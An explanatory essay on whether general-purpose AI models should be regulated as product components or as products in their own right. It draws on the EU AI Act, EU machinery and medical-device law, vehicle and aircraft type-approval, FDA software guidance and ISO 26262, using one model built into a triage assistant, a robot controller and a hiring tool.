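# Should an AI model be regulated as a component or as the whole product?

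## Models, systems, components and products

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. The same model may draft letters in an office program, answer customers on a shop's website and summarise notes in a hospital. Governments can regulate the safety of these products in two broad ways. Under the component approach, the law regulates each finished product and treats the model as one of its parts. Under the model approach, the law regulates the model itself, whatever anyone later uses it for.

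Regulating a model "as the whole product" means regulating the model itself, as the thing its developer puts on the market, rather than the finished robot or medical device that contains it. The choice matters most when a fault in one model appears in many products.

### The model and the system around it

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer sets these numbers by training. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes self-supervision as perhaps the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models. In self-supervised training on text, the developer hides words and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the missing words well. The hidden words serve as the answers, so nobody has to choose a practical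 task in advance. In learning to predict them, the model builds an internal representation of language that lets it translate, write code or sort complaints without specific training for any of these tasks.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a general-purpose model mainly by what it can do. Under Article 3, such a model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of other systems.

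An AI system is the working software that people use. It consists of one or more models plus instructions, data, tools, filters and an interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes models as essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". Models need further components to become systems, but the threshold is low, since the recital's only example of such a component is a user interface. The European Commission applies this threshold to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and the Commission counts it as a system because it has some form of interface.

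The parts around a model can matter as much for safety as the model does. A hospital program might add an instruction to be cautious to each patient's message before sending it to the model, look up medicines in a database, and filter out any reply that names a dose. If the hospital's supplier removes the filter, the product behaves differently although the model is the same. The product can also change when the developer alters the model, even if the supplier changes none of its own code.

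### How a model reaches a product

Many product makers rent a model over the internet, through an application programming interface (API). The model stays on the developer's servers, and the product sends it each input and receives each output. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) explains that the developer can set conditions of access, log how customers use the model, respond to misuse and keep changing the model, while the product maker may have little ability to evaluate or retrain it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) also notes that application developers may have no insight into the model's workings.

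Other developers publish the weights for download. A product maker needs to download them only once, and the developer then loses control over what happens downstream. The product maker can inspect and change the weights, but needs its own computing power to run the model.

Fine-tuning, which is possible by either route, means training a model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can do this without knowing how the original model was built, and that the original developer need not know the purpose. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as closer to joint work. In its example of two firms that tune OpenAI models on their own legal data, the developer contributes the model and the computing, and the firms contribute data and expertise. Both accounts can be right, because a developer that hosts the tuning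 on its own machines takes part in it, while one that has published its weights may never learn of the result.

Two product makers can use different models that descend from the same one without either of them knowing. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) looked at 3,859 applications and found 2,975 models in direct use, of which 2,059 served a single application each. But of the 109,211 models in the fine-tuning chains behind the applications, 98,436 (90.1%) descend from 161 root models, and the longest chain runs to 40 steps. Descent does not prove that a model has inherited a fault, since each round of tuning changes the weights.

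### One model in three products

Three companies might build the same general-purpose model into different products. A medical-software company uses it in a triage assistant, which reads what arriving hospital patients report and suggests who should see a doctor first. The company sells the assistant as a medical device. A machinery maker uses the model in a robot controller that monitors a work area through cameras and slows the arm when a person comes near. A software firm uses it in a tool that ranks job applicants based on their applications.

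In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) uses a medical device company and a supplier of recruitment-screening software as standard cases of what he calls integrators, meaning companies that embed a model in a final application and decide what that application is for. The three makers could obtain the model in different ways. The machinery maker would probably want to run downloaded weights on the machine, because a distant server would respond too slowly for an arm moving near a person. The other two could rent the model, and the medical company might fine-tune it on hospital records.

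If the model tends to drop one condition from a long list of instructions, the triage assistant may fail to apply the rule about infants, the robot controller the rule about people half hidden behind a pallet, and the hiring tool the instruction to disregard age. Each maker would see one odd defect in its own product. EU law classifies the three products under different rules, so the complaints might well go to different authorities.

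### Four things a rule can attach to

To address that defect, a legislator can regulate the part, the finished product, the model or the developer. The robot example shows how these options differ.

| Object of the rule | What triggers the rule | Who must comply | What it means for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part | Supply of a component for a set role in a type of product | The component's supplier | The supplier shows that the component detects people near an arm reliably enough |
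| The finished product | Sale of the product for a stated purpose | The product maker | The machinery maker shows that the arm slows in time, whatever software does the work |
| The model | Release of a general-purpose model on the market | The model developer | The developer documents and tests the model with no particular robot in view |
| The developer | Features of the company, such as its research spending | The model developer, for its conduct as a whole | The company's general safety practices come under review, and the robot plays no part |

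Rules on parts and rules on finished products both belong to the component approach because both set requirements for the model in a specific role, while rules on the model itself apply regardless of its role. The same weights can be a part under one law and a regulated model under another, and the two laws may require quite different evidence.

American writers have argued for regulating the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a debate split between regulating models and regulating their uses, and propose that laws on the most advanced AI cover large developers instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a technical reason, which is that what counts as "the model" keeps changing. Lawmakers had drafted thresholds based on the first, largest stage of training. Developers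 then made "reasoning" models by training an existing model further, and those thresholds would have missed them even though they were plainly at the frontier. If developers move to continual learning, in which the weights change all the time, there may be no fixed model to examine.

That objection also weakens the component approach, because certifying a product depends on its maker knowing which model is inside. A company is a more stable target for regulation, but its good conduct is weak evidence that an assistant triages infants correctly.

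A single company can fall into several of these categories. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that builds its own model into its own system for the market has the duties for both models and systems.

### Why product law suits task-specific AI

Product law starts from a product's intended purpose. The EU AI Act defines this as the use that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use. That use is whatever the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A regulator who knows the purpose can work out which rules apply and how to test the product fairly.

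Task-specific AI fits this scheme well. To build software that finds tumours, a company collects scans in which doctors have marked the tumours and trains a model to reproduce the marks. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, note that older machine learning needed a new labelled dataset and a new model for every task. They cite a model that found brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but did significantly worse on similar scans from another. This narrowness is inconvenient for engineers, but it makes the model easier to regulate, because the regulator knows what the model is for and can test it on cases with known answers.

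Task-specific AI also usually has one responsible maker. Wang and colleagues describe its value chain (the sequence of companies that contribute to it) as tightly integrated, from the choice of data to the finished model. The developer often works directly with the company that will use the system, so both can foresee most of what might go wrong.

A general-purpose model does not fit these arrangements. As Küspert and colleagues observed while the Act was still under negotiation, EU product legislation assumes that every product has an intended purpose, and general-purpose models by definition have no settled one. The work is also divided among many parties, which Wang and colleagues list as data suppliers, computing suppliers, model developers, hosting services, companies that adapt models and companies that build applications. The model developer is far removed from the eventual harm and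 often cannot foresee it. This matters because the law generally limits liability to foreseeable harm and does not, for example, hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by telephone.

Wang and colleagues' strongest argument concerns the word "component". Lawyers can treat a supplied part separately as long as it remains distinguishable after assembly, as a brake does in a car. But fine-tuning changes the part itself. Wang and colleagues argue that once another company has tuned a model or built it into a larger application, nobody can cleanly separate the original model from what was added to see who caused which behaviour. This is most convincing for a case like the triage assistant, where medical training has altered the weights. It is less convincing for a hiring tool that sends applications to an unaltered rented model, because the model remains separate from the software,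 and the software firm can swap in another model and compare the rankings.

Wang and colleagues mostly reject the model approach. Triage, robotics and recruitment raise different concerns, so a rule that covers all three has to rely on what they share, mainly technical properties such as the computing power used in training. They think such rules are broad but shallow. Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and consequences, and keep technical triggers for severe risks that use-based rules cannot practically address.

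This is persuasive for harms that differ from one use to the next. Examining a model will not reveal whether tired nurses override a triage assistant. The dropped instruction is different because its cause lies upstream of all three products, and no single maker is well placed to find it. Even Wang and colleagues do not exempt the developers, who are few and keep control of core components.

### How the EU came to regulate both

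The EU began with products in the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The proposal's recitals, reproduced by EU Monitor, cover AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices, where the manufacturer of the final product is responsible for the AI in it. They also cover stand-alone systems whose intended purpose falls within listed areas, such as recruitment. The proposal covered all three example products but gave model developers only a minor role. Its recitals list suppliers of "pre-trained models" among the third parties that "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies that bear the duties.

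Later that year the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, extended the logic of intended purpose. A compromise text from its presidency, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), provided that general-purpose AI systems have no intended purpose in the Act's sense and that putting one on the market should not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

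The Council had reversed its position by December 2022. In a press release on its common position, it said that certain requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems that might be built into high-risk ones, with the details to follow in a later legal act (Council of the EU, 2022). OpenAI had launched ChatGPT six days earlier. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 applied requirements at an earlier stage, to "foundation models", another name for general-purpose models, before they are built into a system.

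The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a briefing for the final negotiations, compares the two positions and merges them. It puts general-purpose models in a separate title of the law. It leaves supervision of AI systems to national market authorities and gives supervision of the models to a new AI Office within the Commission. Negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December 2023, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

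The resulting law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, according to the summary in the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The chapter on models has applied since August 2025, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. At the end of 2026, the developer in the example already has duties under the Act, while the three product makers are still waiting for the high-risk rules, though older medical-device and machinery law covers two of them.

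## How EU product law certifies AI built into machines and other products

The EU has checked goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices in much the same way for decades, and the AI Act builds on that method. A product law sets essential requirements, for example that a machine must not crush its operator's hand. Before selling a product, its maker must check that it meets those requirements, a step called conformity assessment, and then put the CE mark on it. The maker may do this check alone for most goods, but for riskier ones the law requires a third party, usually a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved.

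Essential requirements are usually too general to test against, so European standards organisations write harmonised standards that turn them into measurements and procedures. A product that follows the right standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat it as compliant unless they have evidence that it is not.

### The two conditions in Article 6(1)

Article 6(1) of the AI Act uses these arrangements to define which built-in AI counts as high-risk. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment for the product.

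Only AI systems can meet these conditions. A general-purpose model is not a system under the Act, so its developer cannot obtain a certificate for the model on its own as a safety component. If forty manufacturers each build the model into a high-risk product, it goes through forty assessments, each time as part of a different product.

The third-party condition excludes many products. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) explains how it works for machinery. Machines listed in Part A of an annex to the EU's Machinery Regulation always need outside assessment. Makers of machines in Part B may assess their own products if they follow a harmonised standard that covers the requirements. AI in either group can be high-risk, because the Act counts a machine as needing third-party assessment even where its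 maker can opt out. AI in a machine that appears in neither part cannot be high-risk under Article 6(1).

The amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026 narrows the condition slightly further. Some products need outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. That requirement alone can no longer cause the AI inside them to be classified as high-risk.

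### What the maker has to show

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, write instructions for users, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also have a quality management system, monitor the product after sale, and report serious incidents. If the AI is a safety component in a product that a manufacturer sells under its own name, that manufacturer generally has these duties. For products such as medical devices, the AI requirements become part of the assessment the product would go through anyway.

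Some of these requirements suit a general-purpose model well. Tests have to match the system's intended purpose, so the medical company in the triage example could write a thousand patient descriptions, run them with the full list of hospital rules, and count how often the assistant drops the rule about infants. Tests required by product law can therefore reveal a model's fault, if the maker thinks to test long lists of rules.

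The data requirements fit less well. The Act requires the data behind a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative for its purpose. The medical company can describe the hospital records it used for fine-tuning, but it probably knows little about the text the developer used to train the original model. Article 25 of the Act requires suppliers and makers to agree in writing on the information they will share, but an agreement cannot make a general training set representative of one hospital's patients. In practice, the maker will have to rely on tests of the finished assistant.

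### Classifying the three products

The triage assistant is itself a regulated product because EU medical-device law treats software with a medical purpose as a device. Software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a class that requires assessment by a notified body, so the assistant meets both conditions in Article 6(1).

Annex III of the Act, which lists uses that are high-risk whatever the product, also includes emergency patient triage. Under the European Union's amendment, the maker of a system that falls under both a product law and Annex III follows the product law's procedure. The starting date is less clear, because the duties for Annex III uses begin eight months before those for AI in regulated products, and no express rule covers a system in both groups. A cautious company would prepare for the earlier date.

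The robot controller is a safety component because it exists to reduce a risk to people. Whether it requires third-party assessment is less clear. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, includes in Part A of its list safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but the weights of a downloaded model stay fixed while the robot runs. If "self-evolving" covers any software that learned its behaviour from data, a notified body must always assess the controller. If it covers only software that keeps learning during use, the controller is not in Part A. A controller sold separately by a supplier might then still come under Part B, which covers devices that detect people, while a maker that built the controller into its own robot might avoid both the list and the high-risk class. The broad reading makes more sense for safety, because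 a model with fixed weights can fail to detect a half-hidden worker just as a changing one can.

No product law covers the hiring tool. It is high-risk under Article 6(2) because Annex III lists recruitment, and this classification doesn't depend on whether the tool is a component. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, which a tool that evaluates applicants from their personal details will normally do. The tool's maker carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently need an outside assessor.

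| Product | Why it is high-risk | Who assesses it before sale | When the high-risk duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage assistant | It is a medical device; Annex III also lists emergency triage | A notified body | 2 August 2028, or arguably 2 December 2027 |
| Robot controller | It is a safety component, if machinery law requires third-party assessment | A notified body or the maker, depending on the machinery list | By 2 August 2028, through machinery law |
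| Hiring tool | Annex III lists recruitment | The maker alone | 2 December 2027 |

The same model therefore goes through three kinds of check. If the model drops conditions from long lists, the notified body that assesses the triage assistant may notice. But that body has no reason to look at the hiring tool, which no outsider examines before sale.

The expertise of these bodies is another weak point. Under the European Union's amendment, a notified body has to use a new list of codes to state which types of AI system it is competent to assess. One code covers generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies such as AI agents. No code covers a model on its own. Bodies that already assess products under the laws in Section A of Annex I can also assess high-risk AI in those products for now, if they have shown that they meet certain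 requirements of the Act. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. So the first certificates for general-purpose models inside medical devices may come from bodies that are still new to the technology.

Supervision after sale is divided in a similar way. The Commission's AI Office has sole authority over most systems whose maker also developed the general-purpose model inside them, but the amendment excludes AI related to products under the Annex I laws. If the model's developer sold its own hiring tool and triage assistant, the AI Office would supervise the hiring tool and a national authority would supervise the triage assistant.

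### Section A, Section B and the move of machinery

Annex I of the AI Act divides the product laws into two lists. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly, so the EU has to write corresponding requirements into the product law.

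The European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Parliament and the Council have empowered it to adopt. Either institution can block such an act by objecting within two months, or within four if the period is extended. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties start for products in Section A. They must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, and they must keep the level of protection consistent.

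The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade points out that the Commission's original proposal did not include the machinery change. During the 2026 negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to move all the Section A products, but the Council resisted. In the end, only the machinery law moved, and the other eleven laws stayed in Section A.

Both positions had a reasonable basis. A machinery maker already assesses hazards, keeps a technical file and answers to a market authority, so a second law on the same robot can mean describing one risk twice in different terms. The amendment's recitals accept that the two laws might overlap and that complying with the Act had proved more burdensome than expected. But they also state that the Act complements product law without duplicating it, because it addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks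 on the model. On that view, moving every product to sectoral law would have replaced one set of AI rules with a dozen, each on its own timetable, and sectors with less expertise in language models than in their own machines could have weakened them.

The Council's position seems stronger for faults shared between sectors, because common rules make it easier for a medical authority and a toy authority to recognise that they have the same problem. Moving machinery out of the common rules does less damage than it might, because the delegated acts must include incident reporting. However, the list of provisions those acts must reflect omits Article 25, so the robot's maker may lose the Act's direct legal basis for demanding help from the model's supplier.

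The products that stayed in Section A received a different concession. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that limit particular duties under the Act where a product law already gives equal or better protection. Each act must name the systems and duties concerned, and it may not lower the overall level of protection. Medical devices are an obvious candidate, since their makers already run quality systems and report incidents. Judging whether the protection is equivalent will be difficult. A medical quality system that controls every change to the maker's own code may still have no procedure for changes to a model rented from another company. If the Commission compared only the headings of the two laws, it could remove the duty that would have covered those changes.

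The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how makers can include the AI requirements in their existing risk and quality procedures. The guidelines might remove much of the duplicate work without changing any duty.

### When an operator interface is a safety component

A component of a product is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. In July 2026, the European Union amended the definition to specify that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It did not change the condition about failure.

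Recital 7 of the amendment is worded more generously to makers than the new paragraphs of Article 6. It states that the provider determines a system's purpose, and that software meant solely for user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation or convenience has no safety function. The new paragraphs exclude AI that serves solely "non-safety related aspects" of such functions, but they include any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if the maker calls it an assistant. Recitals help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

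Under this definition, whether a general-purpose model used as a machine's operator interface is a safety component depends on whether its errors can endanger people. Suppose a factory has a hand-fed metal press, a type of machine on the Machinery Regulation's list, and workers talk to it through a language model. If the model only answers questions from the manual, and separate sensors stop the press whenever a hand enters it, a wrong answer wastes time, so the model is not a safety component. But if the model turns spoken requests into settings for speed and force, and nothing else limits those settings, the press may close too fast on somebody's fingers when the model misses half of an instruction. The model is then a safety component, even if the maker bought it purely for convenience.

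In the hardest case, which falls between these two, a worker asks how to clear a jam and the model leaves out the step of disconnecting the power. The model has not moved any part of the machine, and the injury happens only if the worker follows the advice. The maker could argue that training and a printed manual are safeguards against such an accident. The better view is that this failure endangers people, because anyone who builds an interface to give instructions can foresee that workers will follow them. But the text does not specify how direct the danger must be.

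It is also unclear what counts as a failure. A brake fails when it stops braking, but a language model can give a fluent wrong answer while the software runs as designed. If "failure or malfunctioning" meant only a breakdown, the definition would exclude the most typical fault of general-purpose models. Authorities would do better to compare the answer with what the interface was supposed to provide.

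The classification thus depends more on the rest of the machine than on the model. A maker can avoid the high-risk class by adding an independent limit on speed, which also makes workers safer. But this makes a shared fault harder to trace. If two press makers use the same model with the same defect, only the one without separate safeguards will have to test the interface and report incidents under high-risk rules. An ordinary metal lathe is not on the list, so those rules do not cover its interface, even if a bad answer could lead to a worker losing a hand. General machinery law still requires the lathe's maker to deal with foreseeable hazards, but without the AI-specific requirements.

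### General-purpose systems and the draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help with such cases. The Commission published them for consultation on 19 May 2026, after missing the Act's deadline of 2 February. They have separate parts on general principles, AI in products under Annex I, and the uses in Annex III, and give a non-exhaustive set of examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The draft came out seven weeks before the EU adopted the amended definition of a safety component, so any final version has to deal with the new wording.

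Both routes to high-risk status depend on a system's intended purpose, which makes general-purpose systems hard to classify. An office assistant that can write letters, plan journeys and compare CVs falls under Annex III if its provider advertises it for recruitment, but not merely because it can rank people. If another company gives the assistant that purpose, that company can become the provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties.

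The difficult case is an assistant that its provider sells for "all your office work" without mentioning recruitment. The provider can argue that it never intended that use. A regulator can reply that sorting applications is ordinary office work, so the provider's claim covers it. The regulator's argument is stronger if the sales material does not exclude recruitment. If the small print does exclude it, much depends on whether the rest of the marketing is consistent with that exclusion. If regulators accepted any exclusion at face value, a provider could avoid the rules by adding one sentence, even if the model still ranked applicants exactly as it would in a certified product.

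### Standards that are not ready

The standards that makers would test high-risk AI against are late, and the delay affects some products more than others. The hiring tool's maker may assess its own product with or without harmonised standards. A maker of a Section A product can avoid a notified body only if it has applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the amendment, the presence of AI does not by itself force a maker to use a notified body, but without AI standards or specifications, makers of Section A products mostly can't use the option to self-assess.

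Until the EU has AI standards written for machines, a machine maker can follow those written for the AI Act and have its product presumed to comply. This helps only once the Act's standards exist. The amendment also requires the Commission to request standards that would let a maker satisfy the Act and the relevant product law together.

Notified bodies can assess products without harmonised standards, but each must then decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate". Two bodies could set different limits on how often a model may drop an instruction, and both could certify products that contain that model.

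Older products can also stay outside the rules after the new dates. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The effect of updating the underlying AI model depends on how certificates and changes are treated. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which would matter for a triage assistant in a public hospital.

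### Northern Ireland: goods without business software

Some EU laws on goods still apply in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the agreement on its trade after Brexit. In early August 2026, the list of these laws included the Machinery Regulation but not the AI Act. The EU thought the Act should apply too, but the UK had not yet decided. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade said the machinery part of the July amendment applied in any case. AI requirements were therefore due to cover robots in Northern Ireland through machinery law alone.

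That changed on 10 November 2026, when the EU and the UK adopted a decision on artificial intelligence, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (2026) adds a newly adopted EU act to the Framework's list. Because the Framework deals with goods, the AI Act applies to AI built into them but not to stand-alone business software. It therefore covers the robot controller, but not the hiring tool when a local firm sells it to a local employer. A Belfast company that sells the hiring tool to customers in Dublin still has to comply, because it is supplying the EU market. The triage assistant is a less obvious case because it is also software, but EU medical-device law, which already applies in Northern Ireland, treats it as a device.

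The British government expects the machinery rules to change little in practice. In a letter to a committee of the Northern Ireland Assembly, the Cabinet Office (2026) wrote that most UK machinery suppliers already build for the EU market and would probably meet the AI requirements anyway. The business department found that relatively few machines are likely to reach the high-risk threshold at present, though it expects the number to grow. The boundary is still odd for a fault in a shared model, because the duty to report it can depend on where the model is used. Suppose a Belfast factory uses the same model in a robot and in its personnel office, and the model drops the same kind of instruction in both. The robot's maker could have to report a serious incident that results, while no high-risk rule would require anyone to report the failure in the office.

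## How vehicle, aircraft and US medical device rules treat supplied parts

EU product law examines a general-purpose model only as part of each finished product. Older rules for cars and aircraft let suppliers of some parts, such as headlamps and aircraft engines, get approval for the part alone, and the makers who install it can rely on that approval. US medical-device rules make the device maker responsible for all the software it buys in.

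### Headlamps and aircraft engines

A national authority must approve a new type of car before the manufacturer can sell it in the EU. The vehicle regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) defines type-approval as certifying that a type of "vehicle, system, component or separate technical unit" meets the requirements. The authority can approve a component, such as a headlamp or a tyre, independently of any vehicle. It can approve a separate technical unit, such as a bar that stops cars from sliding under the back of a lorry, only for specified types of vehicle. If a part works properly only together with other parts, the authority restricts the approval and sets conditions for fitting the part.

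The car maker does not have to prove again that an approved headlamp is bright enough. It still has to mount the lamp at a permitted height, and the authority still approves the whole car.

Aircraft engines normally have their own type certificates too. The engine maker runs the engine for long periods on a test stand and shows that it can survive sucking in birds and that the casing will hold a broken blade. The certificate sets limits on thrust, temperature and speed. European engine rules also require the maker to state its assumptions about the installation, and the aircraft maker must then show that its aircraft stays within those limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration has offered something similar for software since 2004. The supplier of an operating system, for example, can have its evidence accepted once and reused in several aircraft.

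Certifying engines separately from aircraft also helps after they are sold. General Electric's CF6-80C2 engine has flown on the Boeing 747 and 767, the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, and the Airbus A300 and A310. If inspectors find a weak part in the engine, an aviation authority can issue an order for that engine, and every airline that flies it must comply, on any aircraft. The AI Act's high-risk rules have no comparable procedure for a model used in many products.

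### Software that a device maker buys in

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices but does not certify the general software inside them. Its current guidance on such software, *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), recommends what device makers should document when they apply to sell a device. A maker that uses off-the-shelf software "generally gives up software life cycle control", the FDA writes, but stays responsible for the device's safety and performance. The agency also warns that software meant for general-purpose computing may not suit a particular medical use.

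MedTech Intelligence lists the questions a maker should answer, including what the software does, how the maker knows it works, and how the maker will keep track of it. The company that makes the triage assistant could test it on patient cases to find out whether it works. Keeping track of it is harder with a rented model, because the model's developer can change the model.

For devices that need the fuller level of documentation, the FDA recommends that the maker audit the software supplier's development methods. A large model developer has little reason to admit auditors from every small device company. Under the guidance, the supplier can instead give the FDA a master file of confidential information, which device makers can refer to without seeing it. The FDA does not approve master files, and consults one only when reviewing a device that relies on it. But if ten device makers relied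 on one file about a model, the FDA would at least know that their devices shared that model.

### Parts built for an unknown vehicle

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, has a method for parts whose supplier does not know where they will be used. It calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, gives microcontrollers and generic software components as typical examples.

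The supplier assumes certain safety requirements and a certain environment, develops the part to suit them, and gathers evidence that it does. It then lists the requirements and its "assumptions of use" in a safety manual. The company that installs the part, the integrator, has to check that the assumed requirements match the real ones and that every assumption holds in its own vehicle. According to ZVEI, if this check fails, the part is either unsuitable or needs extra safety measures around it.

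In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues wrote safety contracts for a real component, which moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader (a construction vehicle with a bucket) to a position the driver has saved. Each contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee. In one, the assumption is that the integrator sets a speed limit of at most 20 km/h, and the guarantee is that the component switches itself off when the vehicle goes faster. Another guarantees that the arm stops within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of the saved position if the error is at most 0.02 radians in the angle sensor, 0.01 in the arm's movement and 0.01 in the component's own command.

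Šljivo and colleagues then put the component into two loaders. The larger one works on closed sites, where imprecise stopping is not a safety matter, so its maker could leave the precision contract unfulfilled. The smaller one often works in public places and raises its arm twice as fast. It needed a better angle sensor, a check on the stored position and a lower speed limit of 10 km/h. The two makers needed different evidence for the same component.

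### Assumptions for the robot controller

The robot controller from the earlier example could follow the same pattern. A specialist supplier might build the controller on downloaded weights, sell it to several robot makers, and guarantee that it reports a person within 2 metres of the arm in 0.2 seconds, with a stated maximum miss rate. The values are illustrative.

| Assumption of use | Could the developer of the general-purpose model state it? |
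|---|---|
| Cameras hang 2.5 to 3.5 metres above the floor and send 20 images a second | No; it can state which image formats the model accepts |
| Light at floor level stays between 200 and 2,000 lux | No, unless it tests for factory lighting |
| At least a third of a person's body is visible | No, unless it tests for this task |
| The arm slows within 0.3 seconds of a command | No; this is a property of the robot |
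| The controller runs on a named computer that returns a result in 0.2 seconds | Partly; it can publish the model's speed on computers it has tested |
| The instructions contain at most 15 conditions | Yes, if it has measured how often the model drops one |
| The weights match a published version exactly | Yes |
| A separate scanner stops the arm if the controller sends no valid signal | Only as a general warning |

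The timing assumptions show why the integrator has to check the whole list. Safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. In the 0.5 seconds that the controller and the arm need together, a person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres, which leaves a margin inside the 2-metre zone. If a robot maker fits a cheaper computer that takes 1.2 seconds, the total rises to 1.5 seconds and the person covers 2.4 metres. The arm could then hit someone even though the model recognised the person correctly.

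Most of these assumptions describe a factory, a camera or a robot that the model's developer knows nothing about. The controller's supplier can state these assumptions because it has chosen one task. But the developer is best placed to measure the limit on the number of conditions, which concerns the fault that the robot shares with the triage assistant and the hiring tool. A short safety manual for the model could therefore be useful even if it covered only a few properties.

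Companies can also state the gap openly in their safety arguments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a sample safety case for a company named RobotCorp, which uses Google's Gemini 2.5 to produce software changes. RobotCorp vouches for the model as it has configured it. But it treats the base model, as supplied, as part of the environment, like the internet, so it relies on the base model without vouching for it. If every customer does this, nobody vouches for the base model they all use.

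### What makes separate certification work

Headlamps, engines and the loader component can be approved separately because each has a fixed function, a measurable specification, a frozen version and known operating limits. Testers need a fixed function to know what to test, and they can disagree about the result if the specification isn't measurable. If the version changes, the evidence is about a part that is no longer in use. An integrator also needs to know the operating limits to tell whether the evidence applies to its own product.

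A general-purpose model has no fixed function until somebody gives it one. A supplier can restrict it to detecting people, but the certificate would then cover the controller for that task, and the model would keep its other abilities. ZVEI explains that ISO 26262 accepts a part with unneeded functions if the integrator can make sure they are deactivated. Engineers can delete or block a routine in ordinary software, but nobody can cleanly remove the ability to write poems from a model's weights. The supplier can instead make the surrounding software accept only "person" or "no person" from the model. This contains the unwanted abilities well in a robot controller, but much less well in an assistant that has to write free text.

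Engineers can easily specify some functions, such as stopping within 0.04 radians, but not others, such as giving drivers appropriate advice. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended different safety requirements depending on whether the function can be specified. It also advised allowing machine learning only in individual components, because most system safety methods do not work on a system that learns everything from sensor to steering wheel. Newer standards have not solved the specification problem. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, has only a few short sections on whether a model's behaviour matches human values, and that its methods are incomplete for language models in cars.

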